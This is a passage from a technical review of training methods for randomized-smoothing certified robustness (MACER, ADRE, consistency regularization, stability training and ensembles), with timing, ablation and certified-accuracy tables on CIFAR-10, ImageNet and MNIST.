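MACER needs k forward and backward passes per image, while SmoothAdv with m noisy copies and T attack steps needs m(T + 1). Zhai and colleagues timed the methods at σ = 0.25, using one NVIDIA P100 graphics card for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet:

| Dataset | Training | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 31 | 150 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 1,990 | 150 | 83 |
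| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 504 | 440 | 62 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian | 2,155 | 90 | 54 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 7,724 | 90 | 193 |
| ImageNet | MACER | 3,537 | 120 | 118 |

On CIFAR-10, a MACER epoch takes 16 times as long as a Gaussian one, as expected with 16 copies per image. A MACER epoch is four times faster than a SmoothAdv epoch, but MACER loses most of this advantage by training for almost three times as many epochs. Stopping MACER at 150 epochs cuts training time to 21 hours but lowers the ACR from 0.556 to 0.531, slightly below SmoothAdv's 0.538.

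How much time MACER saves depends on which SmoothAdv network it is compared with. The one in the table used eight noisy copies and ten attack steps, or 88 passes per image. Zhai and colleagues list the same 83 hours for their SmoothAdv network at σ = 0.50, but that network used only two copies and should have taken about a quarter of the time, or about 21 hours. That would equal MACER's shortened run and be a third of its full run.

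Other groups also found MACER faster than SmoothAdv, by varying margins. Jeong and Shin measured 4.6 hours for Gaussian training, 23.1 for SmoothAdv and 14.1 for MACER at σ = 0.50 on a Titan X card. MACER needed 9.4 GB of memory, three times as much as SmoothAdv. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) reports that SmoothAdv takes 46 times as long as standard training and MACER 21 times as long.

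In *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023) judged that MACER usually needs three times as many epochs and often produces weaker certificates, despite its higher clean accuracy. Their own method, AdvMacer, first runs SmoothAdv's attack and then computes both of MACER's loss terms at the attacked image, so the model is trained both to classify that image correctly and to give it a large radius. They report a higher ACR on CIFAR-10 than either MACER or SmoothAdv, with the same amount of computation as SmoothAdv. This suggests that the attack and the radius term are complementary, though AdvMacer brings back the attack that MACER was designed to avoid.

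### The effect of each hyperparameter

Setting λ to zero removes the hinge and leaves the averaged cross-entropy, the 16 copies and the long training schedule. Zhai and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.50 the results were:

| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 44 | 21 | 6 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 68 | 52 | 33 | 15 | 0.662 |
| 2 | 70 | 53 | 36 | 18 | 0.709 |
| 4 | 66 | 53 | 37 | 19 | 0.726 |
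| 8 | 62 | 50 | 37 | 21 | 0.700 |
| 16 | 60 | 51 | 36 | 21 | 0.711 |

The hinge accounts for about nine tenths of the ACR gain over Gaussian training. Most of its benefit appears by λ = 2, without lowering clean accuracy. Larger weights mainly trade clean accuracy for a few points of certified accuracy at radius 1.5. At σ = 0.25, the hinge contributes only about half of the gain. Without it, the network already has an ACR of 0.488 and a clean accuracy of 82%, against 0.416 and 75% for Gaussian training, so more noisy copies and longer training help considerably on their own.

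Changing γ shows that the hinge works as intended. At σ = 0.50 with γ = 2, the loss stops rewarding increases in radius beyond 0.5. The resulting network certifies 49% of images at that radius, eight points more than Gaussian training, but only 13% at radius 1.25, compared with 15% for Gaussian training. Raising γ to 8 increases certified accuracy at radius 1.25 to 29%. Values above 8 set a target radius too large to certify, and they lower clean accuracy further with no clear gain in ACR.

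MACER's ACR rises with the number of noisy copies used in training. With λ = 12 and σ = 0.50, it is 0.306 for one copy, 0.589 for two, 0.665 for four, 0.699 for eight and 0.712 for sixteen. With one copy, clean accuracy is 36%, far worse than with Gaussian training, which also uses a single copy. A single noisy copy gives no information about how predictions vary with the noise, so the hinge can only reward extreme confidence on that copy.

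The inverse temperature β matters less. At σ = 0.50, the ACR stays between 0.696 and 0.719 for β from 1 to 32 and falls to 0.579 at β = 64. Differences of 0.02 are probably noise if these tests also used 500 images.

### ADRE: penalizing the strongest wrong class

In February 2020, Feng and colleagues published a related method, ADRE (adaptive radius enhancing regularization), that avoids Φ⁻¹ altogether. For an image x with correct class y, it minimizes

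E[ −log F_y(x + ε) ] + λ log G_c*(x).

The first term is the loss of Gaussian training. In the second, G_c* is the smoothed classifier's probability for the strongest wrong class. Training again estimates this by averaging softmax probabilities over k noisy copies. Feng and colleagues rejected vote shares because so few copies give only a coarse estimate, especially with many classes. With eight copies, the strongest wrong class often gets no votes, which would make the logarithm infinite.

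If the image is correctly classified, c* is the runner-up, and lowering its probability increases the radius. If the image is misclassified, c* is the winning class, and lowering its probability reduces its lead over the correct class. The same expression covers both cases, so ADRE has no jump at the boundary between them and, unlike MACER, applies a second term to misclassified images too.

A two-class case shows how ADRE differs from cross-entropy on easy images. Suppose the network gives the correct class the same probability p on every copy. Cross-entropy then raises the raw score of the correct class with a gradient of size 1 − p, and the regularizer adds λp. At p = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, these are 0.01 and 0.099, so the regularizer's gradient is about ten times as large. It approaches λ as p approaches 1 and never falls to zero, because the loss has no lower limit. MACER's hinge has an even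 larger gradient until it reaches its threshold. At σ = 0.5, λ = 4 and β = 1, that gradient is 0.74 at p = 0.99.

The certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50 follow the same order:

| Training | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 65 | 41 | 23 | 9 |
| ADRE, λ = 0.1 | 67 | 48 | 30 | 17 |
| MACER, full test set | 64 | 50 | 35 | 20 |

ADRE used 8 copies and 150 epochs here, so MACER's lead may come partly from its longer training. At σ = 1.00, ADRE's gains over Gaussian training shrink to at most a few points.

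On ImageNet, ADRE used a single noisy copy of each image, so it added little computation. At σ = 0.50 and λ = 0.1, it reached 62% clean accuracy and 42% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, against 57% and 37% for Gaussian training. But the baseline figures are identical to those Cohen and colleagues published, while the ADRE networks were trained with label smoothing and a different learning-rate schedule, so the regularizer may not account for all of the improvement. Feng and colleagues also added the regularizer to SmoothAdv, in both the attack and the weight update, and their certified accuracy curves show a further improvement.

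### Confident votes and consistent votes

Jeong and Shin object to replacing votes with average softmax probabilities, as MACER, ADRE and SmoothAdv all do. A large certified radius requires the correct class to come first on nearly every noisy copy, by any margin. Training on averages excludes networks that are consistently right with modest confidence, although these may be easier to learn. When Jeong and Shin plotted the correct class's lead on each of 10,000 noisy copies of one MNIST digit, the leads ranged over much larger values for the MACER network than for their own, more consistent network.

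In existing networks, confidence can be a poor indicator of certified radius. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) plots the two against each other for the networks of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.25. Some CIFAR-10 images have high softmax scores but small radii, while many ImageNet images have low scores and large radii.

MACER's temperature β partly answers the objection. In the earlier example, one network gives the correct class 0.55 on every copy, and the other gives it 0.99 on nine copies out of ten and 0.01 on the tenth. At σ = 0.5 the first has by far the larger certified radius, but with β = 1 its soft radius is only 0.06, against 0.62 for the second. With two classes and β = 16, the first network's 0.55 becomes 0.96 and its soft radius rises to 0.88, which puts the two networks in the right order. But the hinge loss still penalizes the first network for being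 far below the target radius of 2.0, so training keeps pushing its confidence up even though every vote is already correct.

This mismatch is probably not MACER's main weakness, because raising β, which reduces it, helped only modestly. In the ablation at σ = 0.25, going from β = 1 to β = 16 raised the ACR from 0.513 to 0.556, a smaller gain than the hinge provides, and at σ = 0.50 it made almost no difference. A high β also makes most copies give probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients vanish, as they do for votes.

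Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021), in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, estimated the vote share without softmax or sampling. They pass the mean and covariance of the noise through the network layer by layer, treating the values inside the network as Gaussian. At the output, the correct class's lead in raw score over the runner-up has mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the estimated probability that it wins the vote is Φ(μ/τ). The radius becomes σμ/τ, so the troublesome Φ⁻¹ cancels. Doubling all the raw scores doubles both μ and τ, so the network can't increase the radius just by becoming more confident. Zhen and colleagues report training five times as fast as the earlier state of the art on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times as fast on ImageNet, with a small loss of accuracy. The approximations work best in networks of moderate depth, because the method has to bound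 the correlations between pixels at each layer instead of tracking them exactly.

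## Making predictions agree across noise samples (2018–2020)

Jeong and Shin object to MACER on the grounds that a large radius requires a network's predictions on noisy copies of an input to agree, but does not require them to be confident. This suggests training for agreement directly, with a loss that penalizes the network when its output changes with the noise.

### Stability training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, derived a certificate that grows as the most common class pulls further ahead of the runner-up under noise. They reasoned that robustness to random noise is much easier to achieve than robustness to attacks, so they borrowed stability training, an existing method for classifying noisy images. For an image x with correct class y, the loss is

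−log F_y(x) − λ Σ_c F_c(x) log F_c(x + ε).

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second, weighted by λ, is the cross-entropy between the network's outputs on the clean image and on a noisy copy. Only the first term uses the label, so the second pushes the output on the noisy copy toward the output on the clean image, even if that output is wrong.

On MNIST at σ = 0.7, Li and colleagues certified at least 51% accuracy against any perturbation shorter than 1.4. They also claim that stability training generally works better than Gaussian augmentation. Their evidence is a plot whose baseline they describe only as a network without stability training, so it is unclear whether that network was trained with any noise.

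Jeong and Shin later compared stability training with Gaussian training on CIFAR-10, using the best λ of five for each noise level:

| σ | Clean accuracy, Gaussian (%) | Clean accuracy, stability (%) | ACR, Gaussian | ACR, stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.6 | 72.3 | 0.424 | 0.421 |
| 0.50 | 65.7 | 60.6 | 0.525 | 0.521 |
| 1.00 | 47.2 | 43.5 | 0.542 | 0.526 |

Stability training lowered clean accuracy by about four to five points and did not improve ACR. With λ at 5 or more, certified accuracy fell to 10% or 11% at every radius below the ceiling, as happens when a network assigns every image to one class. On MNIST, stability training raised ACR slightly at all three noise levels.

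*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) is mainly about training on additional unlabeled images, but it also reports a much better result for stability training without them. Switching from Gaussian to stability training lowered clean accuracy by about 3% and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 13%. The penalty weight was 6, in the range where Jeong and Shin's networks collapsed, but the training setups differed in other ways, including the learning-rate schedule. Stability training can evidently work on CIFAR-10, but it depends heavily on the details of the setup.

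Jeong and Shin attribute the weakness of stability training to its use of the clean image. Stability training requires the network to do well at both x and x + ε, but the smoothed classifier evaluates the network only at x + ε. The extra requirement uses up capacity on an input that doesn't affect the votes.

### From the robust error to a penalty

Consistency regularization, the method of Jeong and Shin, leaves the clean image out and pulls the outputs on several noisy copies toward their own mean. The derivation splits the error at radius r as MACER's does, and cross-entropy again handles misclassification. The other part, the robust error, has a simple upper bound:

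1{g(x) = y and R(x) < r} ≤ 1{R(x) < r} = 1{p_A < Φ(r/σ)}.

The inequality drops the condition that g is correct, so the bound applies to the radius for whichever class g returns. Rearranging the certificate gives the equality.

If the base classifier's softmax output F(x + ε) is the same for every draw of ε, then every noisy copy gets the same class, p_A equals 1, and the bound is zero at every radius, so the robust error is also zero. A training loss can encourage constant output without requiring the class that g returns or the value of p_A.

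Consistency regularization uses the average softmax output, F̂(x) = E[F(x + ε)], only as a common target for the individual outputs, whereas SmoothAdv and MACER use average softmax probabilities as a stand-in for vote shares. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 on every noisy copy therefore receives no disagreement penalty, which is appropriate because the correct class wins every vote.

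The full loss for one image is

E[ −log F_y(x + ε) ] + λ E[ KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + ε)) ] + η H(F̂(x)).

The first term is the loss used in Gaussian training. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_c F̂_c log(F̂_c / F_c), which is zero when an output equals the mean and positive otherwise. The third is the entropy of the mean, −Σ_c F̂_c log F̂_c, which is largest when all classes are equally likely. Jeong and Shin added this term because a network could reach zero divergence by giving every class the same probability. They usually fix η at 0.5 and vary λ.

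Constant output guarantees that the votes agree, but outputs can also vary a lot without changing any vote. A conference reviewer of Jeong and Shin's paper pointed out that models with different cross-entropies can have the same share of agreeing votes. In the paper, Jeong and Shin answer that the outputs that minimize the penalty also minimize the share of dissenting votes. This is true at the minimum, but during training the penalty is usually some way above it.

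### An example with two noisy copies

Consider two classes, two noisy copies, λ = 10 and η = 0.5. The table gives the loss for four made-up pairs of outputs:

| Probability of the correct class | Correct votes | Cross-entropy | Divergence | Entropy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 2 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 and 0.60 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 1.80 |
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 3.51 |
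| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

The probability pairs (0.60, 0.60) and (0.90, 0.30) have the same mean, so a loss based only on average probabilities is the same for both. Their cross-entropies are also close, but the divergence adds 2.5 to the loss of the second pair, whose two predictions favor different classes.

The pair 0.95 and 0.60 shows the gap in the derivation. Both votes are correct and the pair has the lowest cross-entropy of the four, but its total loss is twice that of the steady 0.60 because the penalty applies to any variation in the output. Training can therefore lower the confidence on an easy copy to bring it closer to the confidence on a hard one.

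### One copy, two copies or eight

Training estimates F̂(x) by averaging the network's outputs on m noisy copies of x. With m = 1, the average equals the single output, so the divergence is always zero. This leaves the entropy term, which only rewards confident predictions.

The penalty works with as few as two copies (m = 2). For small differences, the divergence is roughly proportional to the squared distance from the mean. The average of m outputs lies closer to those outputs than the true mean does, which multiplies the expected squared distance by (m − 1)/m. The penalty therefore has half its full strength with two copies and seven eighths with eight. Raising λ can make up for the weaker penalty at m = 2, but it has no effect at m = 1, where the penalty is zero.

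Jeong and Shin's MNIST results agree with this. At σ = 1.00, the ACR is 1.740 with two copies, 1.756 with four and 1.762 with eight. The differences are smaller at lower noise. MACER, by contrast, does considerably worse with two copies than with sixteen.

With two noisy copies of each image, training requires two forward and backward passes per image and no attack. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, training took 8.7 hours, about twice as long as Gaussian training but 2.7 times faster than the best SmoothAdv setting. It used no more memory than Gaussian training.

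### Lower but steadier confidence

Jeong and Shin's MNIST histograms also show how the penalty changes a network's outputs. They plot the log-probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class, so a negative value means the network votes for a wrong class.

The histogram for the consistency-trained network is narrower than those for Gaussian training and SmoothAdv, and its values are lower. All three fit on an axis that runs to about 12, whereas MACER's needs one that runs to about 800. A lead of 12 already means odds of about 160,000 to 1, so MACER's larger leads add no votes. The stability-trained network is not comparably steady, although its penalty looks similar.

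The histograms cover a single digit. A narrow histogram far above zero does not give a larger radius than a wide one that also stays above zero.

### Certified accuracy on three datasets

On CIFAR-10, Jeong and Shin compared consistency regularization, added to Gaussian training, with the best released SmoothAdv network at each noise level. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

| σ | Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
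|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.424 | 76.6 | 42.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.552 | 75.8 | 58.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 73.4 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Gaussian | 0.525 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Consistency, λ = 10 | 0.720 | 64.3 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 22.8 | 0 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 0.717 | 53.1 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 29.1 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | 0.542 | 47.2 | 34.0 | 21.6 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
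| 1.00 | Consistency, λ = 10 | 0.756 | 46.3 | 38.1 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 0.785 | 45.6 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 24.1 | 17.7 |

At radius 1.0, the σ = 0.50 network certifies 36% of images, while no Gaussian-trained network at any of these noise levels exceeds 22%, so the improvement over Gaussian training is more than a shift along the usual trade-off. The σ = 0.50 network also matches the ACR of the best SmoothAdv network at that noise level and has 11 points more clean accuracy, but the SmoothAdv network certifies more images from radius 1.0 onward.

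SmoothAdv with the smaller attack radius of 1.0 comes closer to consistency regularization. Both have 64.4% clean accuracy at σ = 0.50, and consistency regularization is one to three points better at every larger radius in the comparison. The SmoothAdv figures probably come from only 500 images, so it is safer to say that the two methods are equally accurate and that consistency regularization takes less compute.

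The ImageNet results, on 500 images, are similar:

| σ | Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Gaussian | 0.733 | 57 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Consistency | 0.822 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 0.825 | 54 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | 0.875 | 44 | 33 | 19 | 12 |
| 1.00 | Consistency | 0.982 | 41 | 32 | 24 | 17 |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 1.040 | 40 | 34 | 27 | 20 |

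Jeong and Shin stress that they used a single setting here, λ = 5, while SmoothAdv's settings were chosen through a search. However, they did lower η from 0.5 to 0.1 at σ = 1.00.

On MNIST, Jeong and Shin report these ACRs:

| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.911 | 1.553 | 1.620 |
| Consistency | 0.928 | 1.657 | 1.740 |
| MACER | 0.920 | 1.594 | 1.570 |
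| SmoothAdv | 0.932 | 1.687 | 1.779 |
| SmoothAdv with consistency | 0.932 | 1.697 | 1.819 |

Across five random seeds on MNIST, the standard deviation was at most 0.007 for any method, so SmoothAdv's lead over consistency regularization there is real. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results come from single runs.

### Adding the penalty to SmoothAdv

SmoothAdv already computes outputs on several noisy copies of an attacked image, so the penalty can apply to those. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00, adding the penalty raised the ACR from 0.785 to 0.816, the highest in the comparison, but lowered clean accuracy from 45.6% to 41.7%. Certified accuracy fell slightly at every radius up to 1.0 and rose beyond that, for example from 14.9% to 17.3% at radius 2.25.

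An earlier version of Jeong and Shin's paper reports a smaller gain in ACR, from 0.785 to 0.799, with a penalty that weighted the divergence and the entropy equally. That classifier had a clean accuracy of 45.2%, and its certified accuracy was at least as high as SmoothAdv's at every other radius listed. For most purposes it is better than the later version's classifier, although its ACR is lower.

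Jeong and Shin did not try the combination on ImageNet. The SmoothAdv networks for ImageNet used a single noisy copy of each image. The divergence is zero with only one copy, so the combination would have required at least twice as many passes.

### What λ and the form of the penalty change

Raising λ moves accuracy from small radii to large ones, up to a point. For MNIST at σ = 1.00, Jeong and Shin give the following certified accuracies in percent:

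| λ | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.3 | 79.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 1.619 |
| 1 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 39.2 | 4.2 | 1.714 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 79.9 | 41.9 | 5.4 | 1.740 |
| 20 | 93.0 | 77.1 | 42.1 | 6.7 | 1.720 |
| 25 | 73.2 | 53.9 | 27.4 | 6.5 | 1.226 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 13.8 | 11.8 | 9.8 | 0.456 |

Most of the benefit appears at λ = 1, with almost no loss of accuracy. Between 5 and 20, raising λ gradually trades accuracy for robustness. Beyond 20 this trade-off breaks down, and at λ = 50 the network's accuracy is close to chance, although its predictions are very stable under noise. Jeong and Shin regard this extreme as a desirable property of a trade-off parameter, but it also means that a slightly too large λ can ruin the classifier.

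They also compared their penalty with two simpler ones, the divergence without the entropy term and the squared difference between the outputs on two noisy copies. The table gives the ACR on MNIST at σ = 1.00, where Gaussian training reaches 1.620:

| Penalty | λ = 5 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 1.732 | 1.677 | 1.603 |
| Divergence only | 1.729 | 1.713 | 1.707 |
| Divergence and entropy | 1.740 | 1.720 | 0.456 |

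At λ = 5 all three give nearly the full gain, so agreement matters much more than how the loss measures it. Jeong and Shin conclude that the entropy term is important because without it a large λ often pushes outputs toward equal probabilities. Their figures support this only weakly. The term adds about 0.01 to the ACR at λ = 5 and 20, and at λ = 50 the divergence alone keeps a clean accuracy of 93.4%, while training with the full penalty collapses. This is probably because nearly equal probabilities do no harm as long as the correct class stays slightly ahead on every noisy copy.

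### Agreement on the wrong class

The bound behind the method does not depend on the label, so a network that gives the same wrong answer on every copy incurs no disagreement penalty. In the two-copy example, the loss is lower for two wrong votes (2.47) than for one right and one wrong (3.51). If the network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.6 on one copy and 0.1 on the other, the penalty pulls both toward 0.35, which weakens the one correct vote.

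Only the cross-entropy term opposes this. When both copies give the correct class a probability of 0.1, they agree, so the divergence has no gradient. Cross-entropy raises the raw score of the correct class with a gradient of size 0.90, and the entropy term lowers it with a gradient of size 0.10, so training still moves toward the right answer. In the earlier version of the paper, the entropy term had the weight λ. At λ = 20, its gradient would be about 4.0, which is larger than the 0.90 from cross-entropy.

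On CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network, clean accuracy falls by about one point at each noise level for the settings in the table above. With a smaller λ, it rises by about one point at σ = 0.25 and 1.00. On ImageNet it falls by two or three points. With the earlier penalty, Jeong and Shin measured a drop of 6.7 points at σ = 0.50 and λ = 20 but only 0.9 at λ = 10. The entropy gradient would outweigh the cross-entropy gradient at λ = 10 too, so the small drop there means real networks are less prone to entrenched errors than the two-class calculation suggests.

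Consistency regularization reduces clean accuracy more in smaller networks. At σ = 0.50 and λ = 10, Jeong and Shin report that clean accuracy fell from 67.0% to 60.5% for a 20-layer residual network and from 65.0% to 59.1% for DenseNet-40, which is also compact. On both networks, SmoothAdv with an attack radius of 1.0 achieved slightly higher clean accuracy and ACR than consistency regularization. A smaller network may lack the capacity to make its outputs both consistent and correct on hard images, in which case the penalty favors consistency.

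A reviewer also objected that consistency regularization had lower clean accuracy than MACER. In the published results, this is true only at σ = 0.25, where MACER reaches 79.5%. The two methods tie at σ = 0.50, and consistency regularization is five points better at σ = 1.00.

### Noise on the weights as well as the input

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, also regularize how outputs respond to noise, but their classifier adds Gaussian noise to the network's weights as well as to the input for every vote. They prove an upper bound on this classifier's error on unseen data that holds for any perturbation within a certified radius. Other things equal, smaller spectral norms of the weight matrices (the largest factor by which each matrix can lengthen a vector) tighten the bound and enlarge the radius.

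Computing spectral norms during training is expensive, so Jin and colleagues use a proxy. Without its activation functions, a network reduces to a single matrix with one row per output. Under Gaussian input noise, the correlation between two outputs equals the cosine of the angle between their rows, and rows that point in similar directions tend to increase the spectral norm. The training loss is therefore

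−log F_y(x + ε) + α Σ_{i,j} |ρ_ij|,

where ρ_ij is the correlation between outputs i and j of the simplified network. Consistency regularization penalizes outputs for varying with the noise, whereas this term penalizes different outputs for varying together. Because training computes it only once per epoch, it adds just 0.5% to 3.3% to the running time. Jin and colleagues set α to 0.1 or 0.2, since larger values can damage training accuracy.

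They report that the regularizer keeps accuracy high and gives a "modest" increase in certified radius on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They show these gains only as curves, and their only baseline is the same training without the regularizer. They state that the results are not comparable with those for standard smoothed classifiers.

Part of the difference comes from their certificate, which is looser than necessary. When p_A = 0.99 and all remaining votes go to one other class, it gives a radius of 1.80σ, while the standard formula gives 2.33σ. The standard formula would also be valid here, because the proof by Salman and colleagues covers any function with values between 0 and 1, including the probability that a network with noisy weights returns a given class.

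## Ensembles as base classifiers (2020–2023)

Consistency regularization trains one network to change its output less under noise. Averaging several networks has a similar effect because separately trained networks make partly different mistakes on the same noisy copy, and it needs no new loss. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) trains k networks with the same architecture and method but different random seeds. The ensemble averages the networks' raw scores on each noisy copy and votes for the class with the highest average. It maps images to classes as a single network does, so it can serve as the base classifier without any change to the certificate. Each vote takes k forward passes instead of one.

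An ensemble can increase the certified radius because it averages the networks' outputs on each noisy copy before the vote. Suppose three networks each classify 80% of noisy copies correctly and err independently. Pooling their separate votes would leave p_A at 0.80. Taking the majority label of the three networks on each copy instead classifies 90% of the copies correctly, and at σ = 0.5 the certified radius rises from 0.42 to 0.63. Real networks gain less because their errors are correlated.

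### The variance of the margin

For a fixed image, let the margin z be the raw score of the top class minus that of a rival class on one noisy copy. Horváth and colleagues attribute the variation in z to randomness in training (such as the initial weights) and to the noise added to the image. They assume that these two sources are independent and that the effect of the noise averages to zero.

Suppose also that only one rival class matters and that z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then p_A = Φ(μ/s) and R = σμ/s, as in the training method of Zhen and colleagues.

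Averaging k networks leaves μ unchanged. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two networks, the variance of the average contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

(1/k²) · [k s² + k(k − 1)ρ s²] = s² · (1 + ρ(k − 1))/k.

Five networks with ρ = 0.5 keep (1 + 2)/5 = 60% of the variance. The standard deviation falls to 77% of its original value, and the radius grows by 29%. As k increases, the remaining share of the variance approaches ρ, so the radius can grow at most by a factor of 1/√ρ:

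| Networks | Gain in radius, ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 22% | 7% |
| 5 | 67% | 29% | 9% |
| 10 | 89% | 35% | 10% |
| 50 | 115% | 40% | 12% |
| Limit | 124% | 41% | 12% |

An ensemble of k networks achieves (k − 1)/k of the largest possible reduction in variance, regardless of how correlated the networks are. Three networks therefore achieve two thirds of it, and five achieve four fifths.

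Training and noise both cause the margin to vary, but once a network is trained, its average margin is fixed and only the noise changes the votes. Suppose the margin averages 2 over all possible training runs, with a standard deviation of 1 from training and 2 from noise. At σ = 0.5, a typical network has a radius of 0.5, and one whose average margin is a standard deviation below normal has a radius of 0.25. With an ensemble of five networks and ρ = 0.5 for both sources, these radii rise to 0.65 and 0.40. The votes are more unanimous because the ensemble reduces the noise variance, and an unlucky training draw lowers the average margin by less because it also reduces the training variance.

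Averaging can also reduce the correct class's share of the votes. If that class's expected margin is negative, a smaller variance makes the margin negative in more of the votes.

### Where the Gaussian model fails

Horváth and colleagues checked their assumptions with 50 small 20-layer residual networks (ResNet-20), using 100 images and 1,000 noise draws per image. Their model fitted very well at σ = 0.25. At σ = 1.0, the average effect of the noise was often far from zero, because a network is not close to linear over such large distances. Defining the fixed part of the margin as the margin's mean over noisy copies of the image, instead of its value at the clean image, largely corrects the fit.

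The check provides little evidence about the tails of the distribution, because a radius above 3.1σ requires fewer than one wrong vote in a thousand, and 1,000 draws are too few to test that. The single-rival formula also overestimates p_A when several classes compete, since the top class must outscore all of them at once.

Without the Gaussian assumption, Chebyshev's inequality gives a weaker guarantee:

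p_A ≥ 1 − Σ s_i²/μ_i²,

where the sum runs over the rival classes. With one rival and μ/s = 2, it guarantees only 0.75, while the Gaussian formula gives 0.977. The bound does show that p_A approaches 1 as the variance shrinks, whatever the shape of the distribution.

For one image, the fitted model predicts that using 50 networks instead of one increases the expected radius by 191% when certification uses 1,000 noisy copies. Using 50 times as many copies with a single network increases it by only 28%. Gains over a whole test set are much smaller, partly because many images are already near the largest radius that the number of copies allows or are misclassified by every network.

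### Ten networks on CIFAR-10, three on ImageNet

Horváth and colleagues combined ten 110-layer networks (ResNet-110) for each of three training methods and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the ACR:

| Training | σ = 0.25, one network | Ten | σ = 0.50, one network | Ten | σ = 1.00, one network | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.450 | 0.541 | 0.535 | 0.648 | 0.532 | 0.607 |
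| Consistency | 0.546 | 0.583 | 0.708 | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0.809 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.527 | 0.560 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.844 | 0.855 |

The gains are 14% to 21% for Gaussian training, 4% to 7% for consistency regularization and 1% to 6% for SmoothAdv. The paper's abstract reports a range of 5% to 21%, which leaves out the weakest results. Consistency regularization and SmoothAdv already make a network steadier under noise, so averaging probably has less variance left to remove.

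At σ = 0.50, the Gaussian-trained ensemble certifies 30% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 22% for a single network, and raises clean accuracy from 66% to 69%. With SmoothAdv training, the ensemble improves certified accuracy by about two percentage points at radii 1.0 and 1.5 but does not improve clean accuracy.

The improvement is too large to be explained by random variation between training runs. At σ = 0.25, 50 Gaussian-trained ResNet-20 networks had a mean ACR of 0.435 with a standard deviation of 0.005. Grouped into ten ensembles of five, the same networks had a mean ACR of 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.003.

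Ensemble size has close to the predicted effect. With Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, ACR rises from 0.434 for a single ResNet-20 to 0.486 for an ensemble of three, 0.500 for five, 0.510 for ten and 0.517 for 50. Three networks give 63% of the gain from 50, and five give 80%.

On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, an ensemble of three consistency-trained 50-layer networks reached an ACR of 1.108, compared with 1.022 for its best member. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 24% to 29%. The SmoothAdv ensemble raised the ACR from its best member's 1.011 to 1.065, but its clean accuracy was two percentage points lower. Its members were trained with three different attack radii, and the weakest had a clean accuracy of only 32%.

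### One larger network, or more noisy copies

A ResNet-110 has about six times as many parameters as a ResNet-20. With Gaussian training, an ensemble of three ResNet-20s beats one ResNet-110 while using 47% of its parameters. However, the ResNet-110 is a weak baseline in this setting, since at σ = 0.50 its ACR is no better than that of a single ResNet-20. With consistency regularization, it takes five ResNet-20s to beat the ResNet-110, using 79% of its parameters and about the same certification time. The five-network ensemble's advantage is small, with an ACR of 0.723 against 0.708 at σ = 0.50 and nearly equal results at the other noise levels.

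Certifying with ten networks costs as much as giving one network ten times as many noisy copies. Horváth and colleagues compared the two at σ = 0.50:

| Training | One network, 100,000 copies | One network, 1,000,000 copies | Ten networks, 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.535 | 0.552 | 0.648 |
| Consistency | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.756 |

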